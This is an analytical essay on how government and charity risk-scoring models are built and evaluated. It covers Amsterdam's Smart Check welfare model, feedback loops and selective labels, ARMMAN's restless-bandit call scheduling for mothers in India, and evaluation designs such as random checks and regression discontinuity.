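Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019 to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city tried to avoid the faults of earlier systems. Amsterdam chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how much each variable adds to a score. The model used 15 variables, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality, age or postcode.

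A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but still opposed the project. It argued that scoring everybody was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That figure may be too low, because it may count only the errors that caseworkers caught. They flagged about 7% of cases, and fewer than half of the investigations found anything wrong, which also gives roughly 3%.

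Like Rotterdam, Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations, about 3,400 in total. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model with the city's cooperation, found that staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", and that the city admitted the label was open to interpretation. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56. If only 7% of all applications deserved investigation, and applications otherwise resembled the training cases, one that scored 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of deserving it. A model trained on cases already picked out as suspicious will flag too many ordinary applicants unless its developers adjust for the lower rate among all applicants.

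The city defined fairness as equal "false positive share", meaning that the same proportion of each group should be wrongly flagged. The first version of the model failed this standard when the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, wrongly flagging 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

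The result for the same model differs under another definition of fairness, which compares how often flags are wrong in each group. Among flagged applicants, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch had done nothing that warranted investigation. A model generally cannot satisfy both definitions if groups differ in how often their applications warrant investigation.

The developers then reweighted the training data. Among cases labeled worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and they did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link between nationality and the label. When they tested the new version on the same applications, the gap by nationality almost disappeared. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, but the city had not checked for bias against parents.

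### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. This time women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations, while the share that proved justified hardly changed.

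Amsterdam's own account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a municipal research site, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

Part of the disagreement may come from the lack of a proper comparison. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced caseworkers' first screening, so the city had no concurrent results to compare it with. *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official entry in the Algorithm Register, suggests that both could be partly right. An enforcement employee checked each application the model flagged, while the rest went to ordinary benefits staff, who could still refer them for investigation. The flagged applications therefore got a second opinion, but this does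 not show which applications a caseworker would have picked without the model.

The 22% difference is also weaker evidence of a new bias than it looks. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 wrongly flagged men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The reversal does show that a correction that worked on old applications could not be relied on for new ones.

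Feedback cannot explain the reversal, because the city did not retrain the model on its own results before the bias changed direction. The likelier causes are chance, a different mix of applicants, or different judgements by the staff who reviewed them. To test for feedback, the city would have had to retrain the model on applications it had screened and compare the result with a model trained on unscreened applications. With at most a few hundred flagged cases from each season, this could take years.

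If Amsterdam had kept the model and retrained it, the model's scores would probably have distorted the new training data. Enforcement staff looked closely at flagged applications, while benefits staff presumably noticed fewer of the errors in the others. The new data would have included applications with missed errors as examples of sound ones.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the Smart Check pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination, and the council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. Amsterdam returned to screening by caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The national register lists Smart Check as out of use.

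France's national welfare agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its risk-scoring model for bias. The Pulitzer Center reported that by June 2025 campaigners were taking the agency to court, claiming that the model discriminates against people with low incomes or disabilities.

### Random checks

An agency that investigates some people at random gets outcomes that do not depend on the score, as a health service does with a hold-out set. In Rotterdam, about 21% of recipients in the random sample had an irregularity, compared with about half in the training data as a whole. An agency can also use such a sample to estimate how often people with low scores have errors in their claims and to check whether a given score means the same thing for different groups.

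Rotterdam drew random samples until 2021 but mixed the results with those of its other checks in the training data. The reporters could not tell which records came from the random sample, and it is unclear whether the city ever used those records separately to test the model. Amsterdam does not appear to have used random checks for Smart Check. Until 2007, the city visited every applicant at home, which avoids selective labels but is very intrusive.

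The more accurate the model, the more irregularities a city misses by replacing some of the model's checks with random ones. If Rotterdam's model was 50% better than chance, finding irregularities in about 32% of its checks compared with 21% of random ones, then 1,000 checks a year would find about 315. Choosing 100 of those checks at random instead would find 10 or 11 fewer.

However, a sample of 100 is too small for most purposes. It would put the overall rate at 21%, give or take 8 percentage points, and include only about seven people under 27. A sample of 400 would reduce the margin to 4 points but still include only about 28 people under 27. The city could draw extra people at random from small groups and give them less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

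Agencies also have to record how they chose each person for re-examination. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Afdoeningsvoorstel motie 'Check de gemeentelijke check'* (2024), another letter to the council, reports that 89% of re-examinations in 2023 found the benefit lawful. The other 11% found a problem, about half the rate in the earlier random sample. Errors may have become rarer, but the city does not explain in the letter how it selected people that year, so the two figures may not be comparable.

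The main objection to random checks is that they put people through an unpleasant process without any reason to suspect them. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), a report for the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, presents an independent committee's advice on the Rotterdam case. The committee accepts that people find re-examinations stressful and that an invitation to one can feel like an accusation. It still recommends combining risk scores with random samples and selection by experts, to break feedback loops and counter tunnel vision.

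The objection also applies to the score. By Rotterdam's own account, a re-examination required no specific suspicion, so a woman the model picked because of her age and her Dutch skills had done no more to prompt one than someone picked at random. Random selection at least spreads the burden evenly. This argument is weaker in Amsterdam, where, if the true fraud rate is close to 3%, about 97 of every 100 random investigations would disturb people whose applications were not fraudulent.

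El Aazani and colleagues suggest making re-examinations more like a service, with help in correcting mistakes and perhaps a small payment for taking part. A random sample is a fair test of the score only if the city checks everyone in the same way. If it spared the random group home visits and asked them only for documents, the extra scrutiny of high scorers would uncover more errors among them even if their claims were no worse. Rotterdam's executive told the council that consultants followed the same procedure however the city had selected someone.

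## Maternal-health and tuberculosis programmes in India

Mumbai's tuberculosis programme recorded which patients seemed to have missed doses but rarely what health workers did about it, whereas Rotterdam knew which benefit recipients it had investigated. Some of the researchers who worked with the tuberculosis data later worked with a maternal-health charity that logged its staff's phone calls. They included the calls as a variable in their model so they could rank women by how much a call would help.

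### Tuberculosis patients and unrecorded help

Tuberculosis treatment takes about six months, and patients who miss doses risk death, reinfection and drug resistance. Mumbai adopted a system called 99DOTS, in which the packaging of each daily dose hides a phone number. The patient sees the number when taking out the pills and calls it for free. If the patient has not called by the afternoon, the patient and a health worker get a text message. The worker may then phone the patient and, after several days without a response, visit the patient's home.

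Killian, Wilder and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Prescribe Interventions for Tuberculosis Patients Using Digital Adherence Data*, analysed the records of nearly 17,000 patients from February 2017 to September 2018. Workers had seldom logged their calls and visits. If a patient misses a week of doses and then takes every dose the next week after a worker visits, the records show only the missed doses and the recovery. A model trained on many such records predicts that these patients will recover, so it gives them a low risk score and the worker visits other patients instead. This is the Scottish retraining problem, except that it arises before anyone has used a model.

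Logging the visits would not have been enough, because workers contact the people who miss doses. A model that used "visited" as an ordinary input would associate visits with missed doses and could treat a visit as a sign of higher risk.

Killian and colleagues could not determine when workers had visited patients, so they looked for periods in which a visit was unlikely. The workers' dashboard marks patients as needing "high" attention if they missed four or more doses in the past seven days and "medium" if they missed none or one. Patients who missed two or three keep their existing mark. Based on conversations in Mumbai, the researchers assumed that workers visit only patients marked high. They trained a model on patients marked medium to predict, from one week of calls, whether each patient would be marked high in the next. The outcome label is set on the day a patient is marked high,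 before a visit could affect it.

The resulting score estimates a patient's risk if they receive the usual texts and phone calls but no home visit. It can therefore guide visits, but a worker who used it to decide whom to stop phoning would repeat the original mistake, because the score assumes the calls will continue. The method also depends on workers following the dashboard, and it does not remove the lasting effects of earlier visits. For example, a patient who returned to medium after a visit may be staying there because of that visit.

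The researchers compared their neural network with a count of missed doses. When the count flagged patients at three missed doses and the network was set to the same false-alarm rate, the network caught 248 of the patients in the test data who later reached "high", and the count caught 204. The network flagged patients before 360 of their doses were missed, compared with 204 for the count. To catch 80% of the patients who reached "high", the network would wrongly flag 41% of the others and the count 63%. Health workers had not yet used the network, so nobody knew whether it would improve treatment.

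The label also records whether a patient called, not whether they took the pill. Nearly 15% of patients with a known result called on fewer than a quarter of the days and still completed treatment successfully. The method works only over short periods. Virtually every patient sees a worker several times in six months, so the researchers could not screen out workers' help when they predicted the final result of treatment.

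### From risk to benefit

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, runs mMitra, a programme that sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers by phone, usually once a week. According to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), about 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and about 22% drop out within three months. Staff can phone only a small number of the women each week to encourage them to keep listening.

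ARMMAN's first model ranked women by their risk of losing interest. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes the model, which was built from the call records of more than 300,000 women, and reports that calls based on it raised engagement by 61% in a pilot. But there can be far more women at high risk than staff can phone in a week, and the ranking does not identify those who would respond. For example, a woman who has lost her phone is certain to miss her messages, but calling her would not help.

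The researchers therefore used a restless bandit model. In a bandit problem, a gambler with limited coins chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. In the restless version, the machines change even when nobody plays them. Here each woman corresponds to a machine and each staff call to a coin. Women start and stop listening on their own, and a call changes the odds of either.

Formally, a woman's state is 1 in any week when she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise. Her behaviour depends on four probabilities of listening next week:

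- p₀ and p₁, if nobody calls her and her state is now 0 or 1
- q₀ and q₁, if somebody calls her and her state is now 0 or 1

Each week of listening earns one point, and a discount factor β, just below 1, makes later weeks count slightly less. The aim is to earn as many points as possible with at most K calls a week. Finding the best schedule for thousands of women at once is computationally infeasible, so the researchers use a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle published in 1988. Imagine that staff earn a bonus of λ points for each week they leave a particular woman alone. If the bonus is small, they should call her when a call would help, and if it is large enough, they should not. Her Whittle index is the smallest bonus that makes the two choices equally good:

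W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q(s, no call) = Q(s, call)

Q is the expected total of points and bonuses from making that choice now and the best choices afterwards. Each week, staff call the K women with the highest indices.

If a call makes no difference to a woman who is already listening, the index for a woman who is not listening works out as

W(0) = β(q₀ − p₀) / (1 − β(p₁ − p₀))

The numerator is how much a call raises a woman's chance of listening next week. The denominator accounts for how long the gain lasts, and it is small when women who start listening tend to continue. When β is very close to 1, the index is the number of extra weeks of listening that one call produces.

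Take two women who are not listening now:

| | Woman A | Woman B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening next week without a call | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of listening next week with a call | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of continuing once she listens | 60% | 90% |
| Extra weeks of listening from one call | 0.11 | 1.00 |

A has a 95% chance of missing next week's messages, compared with 80% for B. A programme that used a risk score to choose whom to call would call A, but calling B gains nine times as much.

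Ranking women by next week's gain alone can also select the wrong ones. Suppose a call raises woman C's chance of listening from 60% to 95%, and she then continues 90% of the time. Her gain next week is 35 percentage points, more than B's 30. But C would probably have come back soon without the call, so it adds only half a week of listening in total. In a simulation designed to expose this problem, ranking by next week's gain did worse than choosing women at random.

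Benefit is a better basis than risk for choosing whom to call if the aim is to increase listening as much as possible with a fixed number of calls. But A may then never get a call. She may respond poorly because she shares a phone or works long hours, and a charity might reasonably put her first even if the gain is small. Benefit is also harder to estimate, because it is the difference between two risks and one of them can be learned only from people who got help. Staff sometimes seem to consider benefit informally. In Colorado, for example, teams may have passed over high-scoring families because the agency had recently investigated them.

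### Two trials of listening

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports a seven-week trial that began in late April 2021 and randomised 23,003 women to three groups. In one group, staff phoned only women who asked for a call. In each of the other two, staff also phoned an average of 225 women a week, choosing them by order of enrolment in one and by Whittle index in the other.

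The researchers counted "engagement drops" by subtracting the number of women listening each week from the number listening at the start, then adding up the weekly differences. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| | No extra calls | Enrolment order | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women listening at the start | 3,661 | 3,647 | 3,571 |
| Engagement drops over seven weeks | 1,944 | 1,843 | 1,322 |
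| Total weeks of listening | 23,683 | 23,686 | 23,675 |

The index group had 622 fewer drops than the group without extra calls, a reduction of 32% (p = 0.044). The group called in order of enrolment had only 5% fewer drops than the group without extra calls, a difference that could easily be chance. The index group also had 28% fewer drops than the enrolment-order group, but the evidence for that difference is weaker (p = 0.098).

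The main result is less secure than it looks, because the last row shows that the three groups listened for almost exactly the same number of weeks. The index group's advantage comes from matching the others after starting with 90 fewer women listening. If that gap would have lasted all seven weeks without calls, the calls added about 620 weeks of listening. If it would have averaged half its starting size, they added about 300. The researchers adjusted for details recorded at registration, such as age and income, but do not list the woman's starting state among them.

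The second trial is stronger on this point because the researchers checked that the groups began with similar levels of listening. Verma and colleagues report that 9,000 women were split into three equal groups. In two of the groups, staff made 300 calls a week for six weeks, guided by a model trained differently for each group. The group without calls had 1,765 engagement drops. Compared with that group, the older training method prevented 181 drops, or 10%, and a newer one called decision-focused learning prevented 560, or about 31%.

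The older method fits the four probabilities as accurately as possible and then calculates the indices. Decision-focused learning trains the model to choose calls that would increase listening. An error about a woman far from the cut-off does no harm, so the model can give up accuracy on her to get the close decisions right. To train it, analysts must estimate what would have happened under a different choice of calls. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) does this by importance sampling, which gives more weight to past records that match the new choices, so the estimate still depends on who got calls in the past.

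### When one woman's call depends on the others

With a fixed number of calls, whether a woman gets one depends on who else is in her group. If a woman with a high index joins, somebody at the cut-off loses her call. Standard statistical tests assume that people's results are independent, so the tests' margins of error may be wrong here. Most women also never get a call, and random differences among them can hide the effect on those who do.

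*Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (Mate, Wilder and colleagues, 2023) deals with the second problem by swapping women between groups in the analysis after the trial. If two women were in different groups and staff would not have called them in either, trading their places would not have changed who was called, so analysts can average their results. Averaging over all such swaps removes much of the noise without biasing the estimate. For the 2021 trial, it raises the estimated number of drops prevented from 622 to 815. This is somewhat reassuring about the unequal start, since much of the gap was probably among women nobody phoned, but the paper gives no margin of error for the new figure.

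Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, leave the uncalled women out. They run the model on the control group as well, without making the calls, and compare the women it picks there with the women staff actually called:

effect per call = average result of women called − average result of women the model would have called in the control group

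Suppose each group has 3,000 women, staff call 300 of them, and each call adds one week of listening. The group's average rises by only 0.1 weeks. If women's listening has a standard deviation of four weeks, the margin of error is 0.2 weeks, so the trial would probably miss the effect. Comparing the 300 called women with their 300 counterparts gives an effect of 1.0 weeks, with a margin of error of about 0.6.

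Boehmer and colleagues prove that their method gives valid confidence intervals in large samples when staff make all the calls at once. For calls spread over several weeks, they rely on simulations. Applied to the 9,000-woman trial, their method does not clearly show that the average call worked under the older training method. Under decision-focused learning, the confidence interval for the average call's effect only just reaches zero, and the calls in the first weeks had a clear effect. By the end, staff had phoned 60% of each group, so they had probably moved on to women who had less to gain.

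### From listening to health

ARMMAN used the model from April 2022, and Verma and colleagues say it had served more than 350,000 mothers when the project ended in summer 2025. The model maximises listening to voice messages, which matters only if listening improves health. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) cites some evidence that it does, from an earlier trial by Hegde and Doshi in which the messages improved infant-care knowledge and birth weight.

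A trial with 60,464 women tested whether about 12,000 staff calls improved health knowledge and behaviour. The calls increased listening, but the women's answers to a later survey did not clearly differ between the groups.

A second trial had 34,453 women and a revised survey of 23 questions. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, highlight three answers from the first two of its three cohorts:

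| Answer | Control group | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Google's *Making every call count* presents these as women being 22% and 28% more likely to take the supplements and nearly 9% more able to report their baby's weight. The increases are five to seven percentage points and are weak evidence of an effect. With 23 questions, chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05, and none of the three results remains significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. The third cohort showed no significant difference. The researchers attribute this to its women already listening more, a plausible explanation that they proposed after seeing the results.

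The comparison also favours the called group. That group includes only women who picked up the staff call, about 77% of those selected, while the control group includes women who might not have picked up. Women who are easy to reach may be more likely to take supplements. The researchers matched the two groups on the Whittle index, which measures the expected gain from a call and may not capture this difference.

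The question about birth weight may measure the baby's weight rather than the mother's knowledge of it. An answer counted as correct only if the baby weighed at least 2.5 kg, so a mother who accurately reported 2.3 kg scored zero. About 99% of both groups said they knew the weight. If the difference between the groups is real, the called women may have had heavier babies, which would matter more than better recall, but the trial was not designed to establish that.

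If the explanation for the third cohort is right, giving every week of listening the same value is a weakness in the model. Messages repeat important advice, so a woman who has missed most of them may gain more from one extra week than a regular listener.

### What the model still has to learn from

Including the call in the model removes the main cause of the retraining problem, because the model then has separate estimates of a woman's chance of starting to listen with a call (q₀) and without one (p₀). If she starts listening after a call, that changes the estimate of q₀ but not of p₀, so retraining on her data does not lead to a prediction that she never needed the call.

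The separation is incomplete if a call has effects that last beyond the week and do not show in the woman's state. Suppose the call also makes woman B more likely to come back on her own after a later lapse. Those later weeks count as weeks without a call, so p₀ might rise from 20% to 30% in the records. Her index would then fall from 1.0 to 0.5, and effective help would again lower her priority. Boehmer and colleagues found signs that the calls have long-lasting effects, though these could reflect women continuing to listen once they start.

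A shortage of past calls is a more immediate problem. For the 2021 trial, the researchers had records of 4,238 women but few calls to each, so they sorted the women into 40 clusters and gave everyone in a cluster the same probabilities. Some clusters had no usable data on calls, and the researchers filled the gaps with a rule of thumb. Even with 20 recorded calls, a chance of listening estimated at 50% could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. The clusters are also based on how women behave without calls, and women who behave similarly without a call may respond differently to one.

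Using the index can make the data shortage worse. In the first week of the 2021 trial, the index group's calls all went to women in four clusters, while the enrolment-order group's calls went to women in 20. If the first model underestimates how much a cluster would benefit, staff stop calling the women in it, and the mistake can persist because of selective labels. Calling some women at random or in order of enrolment would keep supplying the missing data.

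A newer system, for the Indian government's much larger Kilkari programme, builds in some of this variety. It learns what time of day to send each woman her recorded message, starting with random times and keeping some randomness in its later choices. In Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues (2025), *Learning to Call*, women answered 46.3% of the calls timed by the system and 44.8% of those made at random times. The groups had differed by half a point beforehand, so the gain may be closer to one point. Every call attempt provides data on whether a time suits a woman, so this model gets far more data than one that depends on a few staff calls. However, its outcome is whether she answers the phone, which is even less directly related to health. The data are also changing for reasons unrelated to the system. In its *Q4 2025 2026 Impact Report* (2026), ARMMAN says that Kilkari now draws on an upgraded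 government tracking portal, which it expects to improve the quality of user data. If more of the phone numbers are correct, women will answer more often whatever time the system chooses.

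## Which evaluation designs can detect feedback

If more women answer Kilkari's calls next year, the cause could be better phone numbers, better timing or both. Other agencies that act on a score face the same difficulty, and they need to answer three separate questions:

1. Did acting on the score change outcomes?
2. Did it change what staff record?
3. Would a retrained model give different scores because of it?

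A programme can affect outcomes and recorded data differently. In the VHA's opioid trial, deaths may have fallen while recorded events stayed level, so a model retrained on those events would have reflected almost none of the benefit. In Allegheny, an investigation that finds nothing wrong may leave a child no safer, but it stays on file and can raise the family's next score.

To answer the first question, an evaluator also has to state what the score is being compared with. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a model, such as applying manual rules or leaving the choice to staff. An evaluator who compared the score with no help would credit it with the whole effect of the nurses' work.

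### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Agencies often monitor a score by checking whether it still ranks people correctly. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who had the outcome above a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Assigning scores at random would give an expected AUC of 0.5.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a score can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or improves. In the paper's example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they have the least time left. But fast-growing tumours respond better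 to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited most.

The table shows invented numbers for this example and for an effective programme of nurses' visits. Each group has 100 people. The bad outcome is death within six months for the cancer patients and an emergency admission for the others.

| | Bad outcomes, higher-risk group | Bad outcomes, lower-risk group | AUC |
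|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy for everyone | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours only | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |
| No nurses' visits | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Visits for the higher-risk group | 35 | 30 | 0.53 |

A manager who kept whichever tool had the higher AUC would keep the harmful one. Its AUC rises when 20 more cancer patients die, while the other tool's AUC is little better than chance after the visits prevent 15 admissions.

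A change in AUC can be informative if the evaluator knows who got help before the score was introduced. Suppose an agency uses a score to direct help to high-risk people. If nobody got help before, a fall in AUC means the help worked, because the high-risk group's outcomes have moved closer to everyone else's. If everybody got help before and the agency has withdrawn it from low-risk people, the same fall means harm, because the low-risk group's outcomes have got worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these results for two groups whose characteristics stay the same and whom staff previously treated alike. Most agencies are in neither position; Scottish GPs, for example, were already helping some frail patients before SPARRA existed.

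Calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, has a similar problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated before launch and equally well calibrated afterwards, using it has not changed outcomes. Either staff are making the same decisions as before, or they have changed them only for people whom the treatment does not affect. Stable calibration, the result a monitoring team would most like to see, is therefore a sign that the score is useless. Outside the proof's assumptions, it is not a reliable sign of uselessness either, because two changes can cancel out. If visits cut a 40% risk to 32% and a bad winter then raises it by a quarter, the recorded rate is 40% again.

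Retraining can make a harmful score look even better. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Without ECMO they die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. Later improvements in ECMO might save such patients, but the hospital would have no records to show it.

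Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If they usually do and accuracy falls, the treatment may be working. If they ignore the model, something else must explain the fall. This helps identify the cause, but it cannot distinguish a successful treatment from a new drug that arrived in the same year. Official guidance is less demanding. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the US and European medicines regulators plan for monitoring after launch but focus on predictive performance.

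### Evidence from simulations

Vaid and colleagues (2023) used a simulation to estimate how much damage feedback could do in hospitals. They took 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the two institutions named by Belli (2023), in *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings*. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after admission. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises the results of three scenarios:

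- The hospital uses a model that predicts deaths, then retrains it once. The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it correctly leaves unflagged.
- The hospital uses a model for kidney injury and later builds one for deaths. The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity.
- The hospital introduces both models at once. Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

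In the second scenario, feedback passes from one score to another that predicts a different outcome. Vaid calls this a "model-eat-model world" in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* The VHA could have this problem, since some patients with opioid prescriptions may get a case review because of STORM and a clinician's call because of REACH VET. Withholding one score for some patients would not remove the other score's effect from their records.

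No clinician acted on the predictions in the simulation, so the size of the losses depends on the researchers' assumptions about how clinicians would respond and how well treatment would work. The range of 9% to 39% is also too wide for a hospital to know whether its own loss would be minor or serious.

Retraining can improve a model when ordinary drift is the main problem. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. In a simulation of 2018 to 2023, its average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022, during the pandemic.

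In *A Data-Driven Simulation of the New York State Foster Care System*, Du, Ionescu and colleagues (2022) simulated the effect of replacing New York's hotline screeners with a model like Allegheny's. They used federal records from 2000 to 2017 to estimate how many children enter care each month and how long they stay. In every setting they tried, the algorithm increased the number of children in care, and the increase was largest when it could easily distinguish children headed for long stays from those headed for short ones.

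In the simulation, a better algorithm puts more children in care largely because of one assumption. The federal data cover only children who entered care, so the researchers had to assume what happens to everyone else. They assumed that screeners accept 70% of reports about children headed for long stays and that investigators then confirm 70% of those. Out of 1,000 such reports, 490 children enter care. An algorithm that recognised and accepted all 1,000 would send 700 into care, because the simulated confirmation rate stays at 70%. In reality, the extra 300 reports might be weaker, and investigators might confirm fewer of them. Du and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which their reviewers raised.

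In the simulation, the algorithm alone also determines decisions, whereas Allegheny's staff often override their algorithm, and the share of children they investigated rose by only about two percentage points under its LASSO version. The simulation closely forecast the actual numbers of children in care in 2018, which supports its account of how children move through foster care but does not test its assumptions about the algorithm.

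A simulation can show that an effect follows from certain assumptions and which assumptions matter most, but it cannot show that staff will behave as assumed. Before a launch, analysts could also test their planned evaluation by creating artificial records with a feedback effect of known size and checking whether the evaluation detects it. Vaid and colleagues make a similar recommendation, advising developers to simulate their plan for updating a model at each site where they intend to use it.

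### Why readmissions fell in Camden

The Camden Coalition in New Jersey sends nurses, social workers and community health workers to visit people who keep returning to hospital. It chooses patients by their past admissions and complex needs rather than by a machine-learning score, but evaluators face the same problem with either method because patients are at an extreme when they join.

In *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020), Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues randomised 800 patients to the programme or to usual care. The programme was intensive, with an average of 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls per patient. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of patients in the programme were readmitted, compared with 61.7% of those in usual care. The adjusted difference was 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.0 to 7.6).

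The share of the programme's patients with a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after they joined the trial than in the six months before. It fell by the same amount in the group that got usual care. To join the trial, patients had to have had an admission in those earlier six months, on top of the one during which they enrolled, so the share started at 100% and could only fall. An evaluator who looked only at the programme's patients would have wrongly credited the programme with a large effect.

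This is regression to the mean, the return from an extreme towards the average, which REACH VET's evaluators also had to allow for. It happens even if nobody's health improves. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 20% chance of a hospital admission every six months, regardless of earlier admissions. About 200 will have one in the first half of the year. If a programme enrols those 200 and does nothing for them, about 40 will have an admission in the second half, an apparent fall of 80%.

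The choice of baseline can even reverse the result. Finkelstein and colleagues found that the share of the programme's patients with an admission was 29 percentage points higher in the six months after enrolment than in the period from 12 to 18 months before it. The patients had enrolled during a spell of poor health that began after that earlier period.

An error like this could also damage a retrained model. Analysts who believed that the programme had prevented admissions in 38% of its patients might add those admissions back and estimate the untreated risk at 100%, rather than the roughly 62% expected based on the control group. The records needed no such correction if the programme made no difference to admissions.

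Comparing outcomes with a model's predictions avoids most of this trap. A model trained to predict the next six months from the previous six already accounts for the many frequent patients who will not return, and would predict a rate near 62% for patients like Camden's. The comparison still cannot separate the effect of help from drift. The people with the highest scores also tend to include those whose risk the model has overestimated, so their outcomes will look somewhat better than predicted even if nobody helps them.

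The trial does not rule out a modest benefit, since a fall of up to six points would be compatible with the results. Usual care was also improving. The Coalition was leading a citywide campaign to get patients to a primary-care appointment within a week of leaving hospital, which may have helped the control group.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

When an agency treats people differently above and below a cut-off score, evaluators can use regression discontinuity, which compares people just above the cut-off with people just below it. The two groups should be alike except in how the agency treats them. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System illustrates this design, although it serves schools rather than a health or welfare agency.

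The system uses more than 40 characteristics to estimate a pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, and labels the pupil low, moderate or high risk. About 11% get the high-risk label. The state advises schools to attend to these pupils first but does not prescribe what to do. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated the labels using data on about 215,000 eighth-graders in four cohorts.

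Fewer than 70% of pupils labelled high-risk finished on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate. Most of that gap must have existed before anyone saw a label, but a simple comparison would make the high-risk label look harmful.

The system adds a margin of about 0.03 to each predicted chance of graduating, and gives the high-risk label if the total is below 0.785. A pupil with a prediction of 0.754 is therefore high risk and one with 0.756 is moderate, though they are almost the same. Perdomo and colleagues fitted a straight line to graduation rates on each side of the cut-off, using only pupils within 0.01 of it:

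graduation = α + τ × high + γ × distance + β × distance × high

Here "distance" is the pupil's total minus 0.785, and "high" is 1 for pupils below the cut-off and 0 for the others. γ and β let the two lines have different slopes, and α is the graduation rate just above the cut-off. τ (tau) is the jump between the lines at the cut-off, which estimates the effect of the high-risk label.

The estimate is a rise of 4.8 percentage points in on-time graduation, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. For the cut-off between low and moderate risk, the estimated rise is 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both estimates suggest that the labels helped, but both confidence intervals include zero.

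The uncertainty is large because few pupils are close to a cut-off. The researchers also left out districts that never logged in to see the scores, so the main estimate used only 1,888 of the 215,000 pupils. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many pupils, or 16 cohorts instead of four. Using a wider band around the cut-off would add pupils sooner, but the pupils being compared would be less alike.

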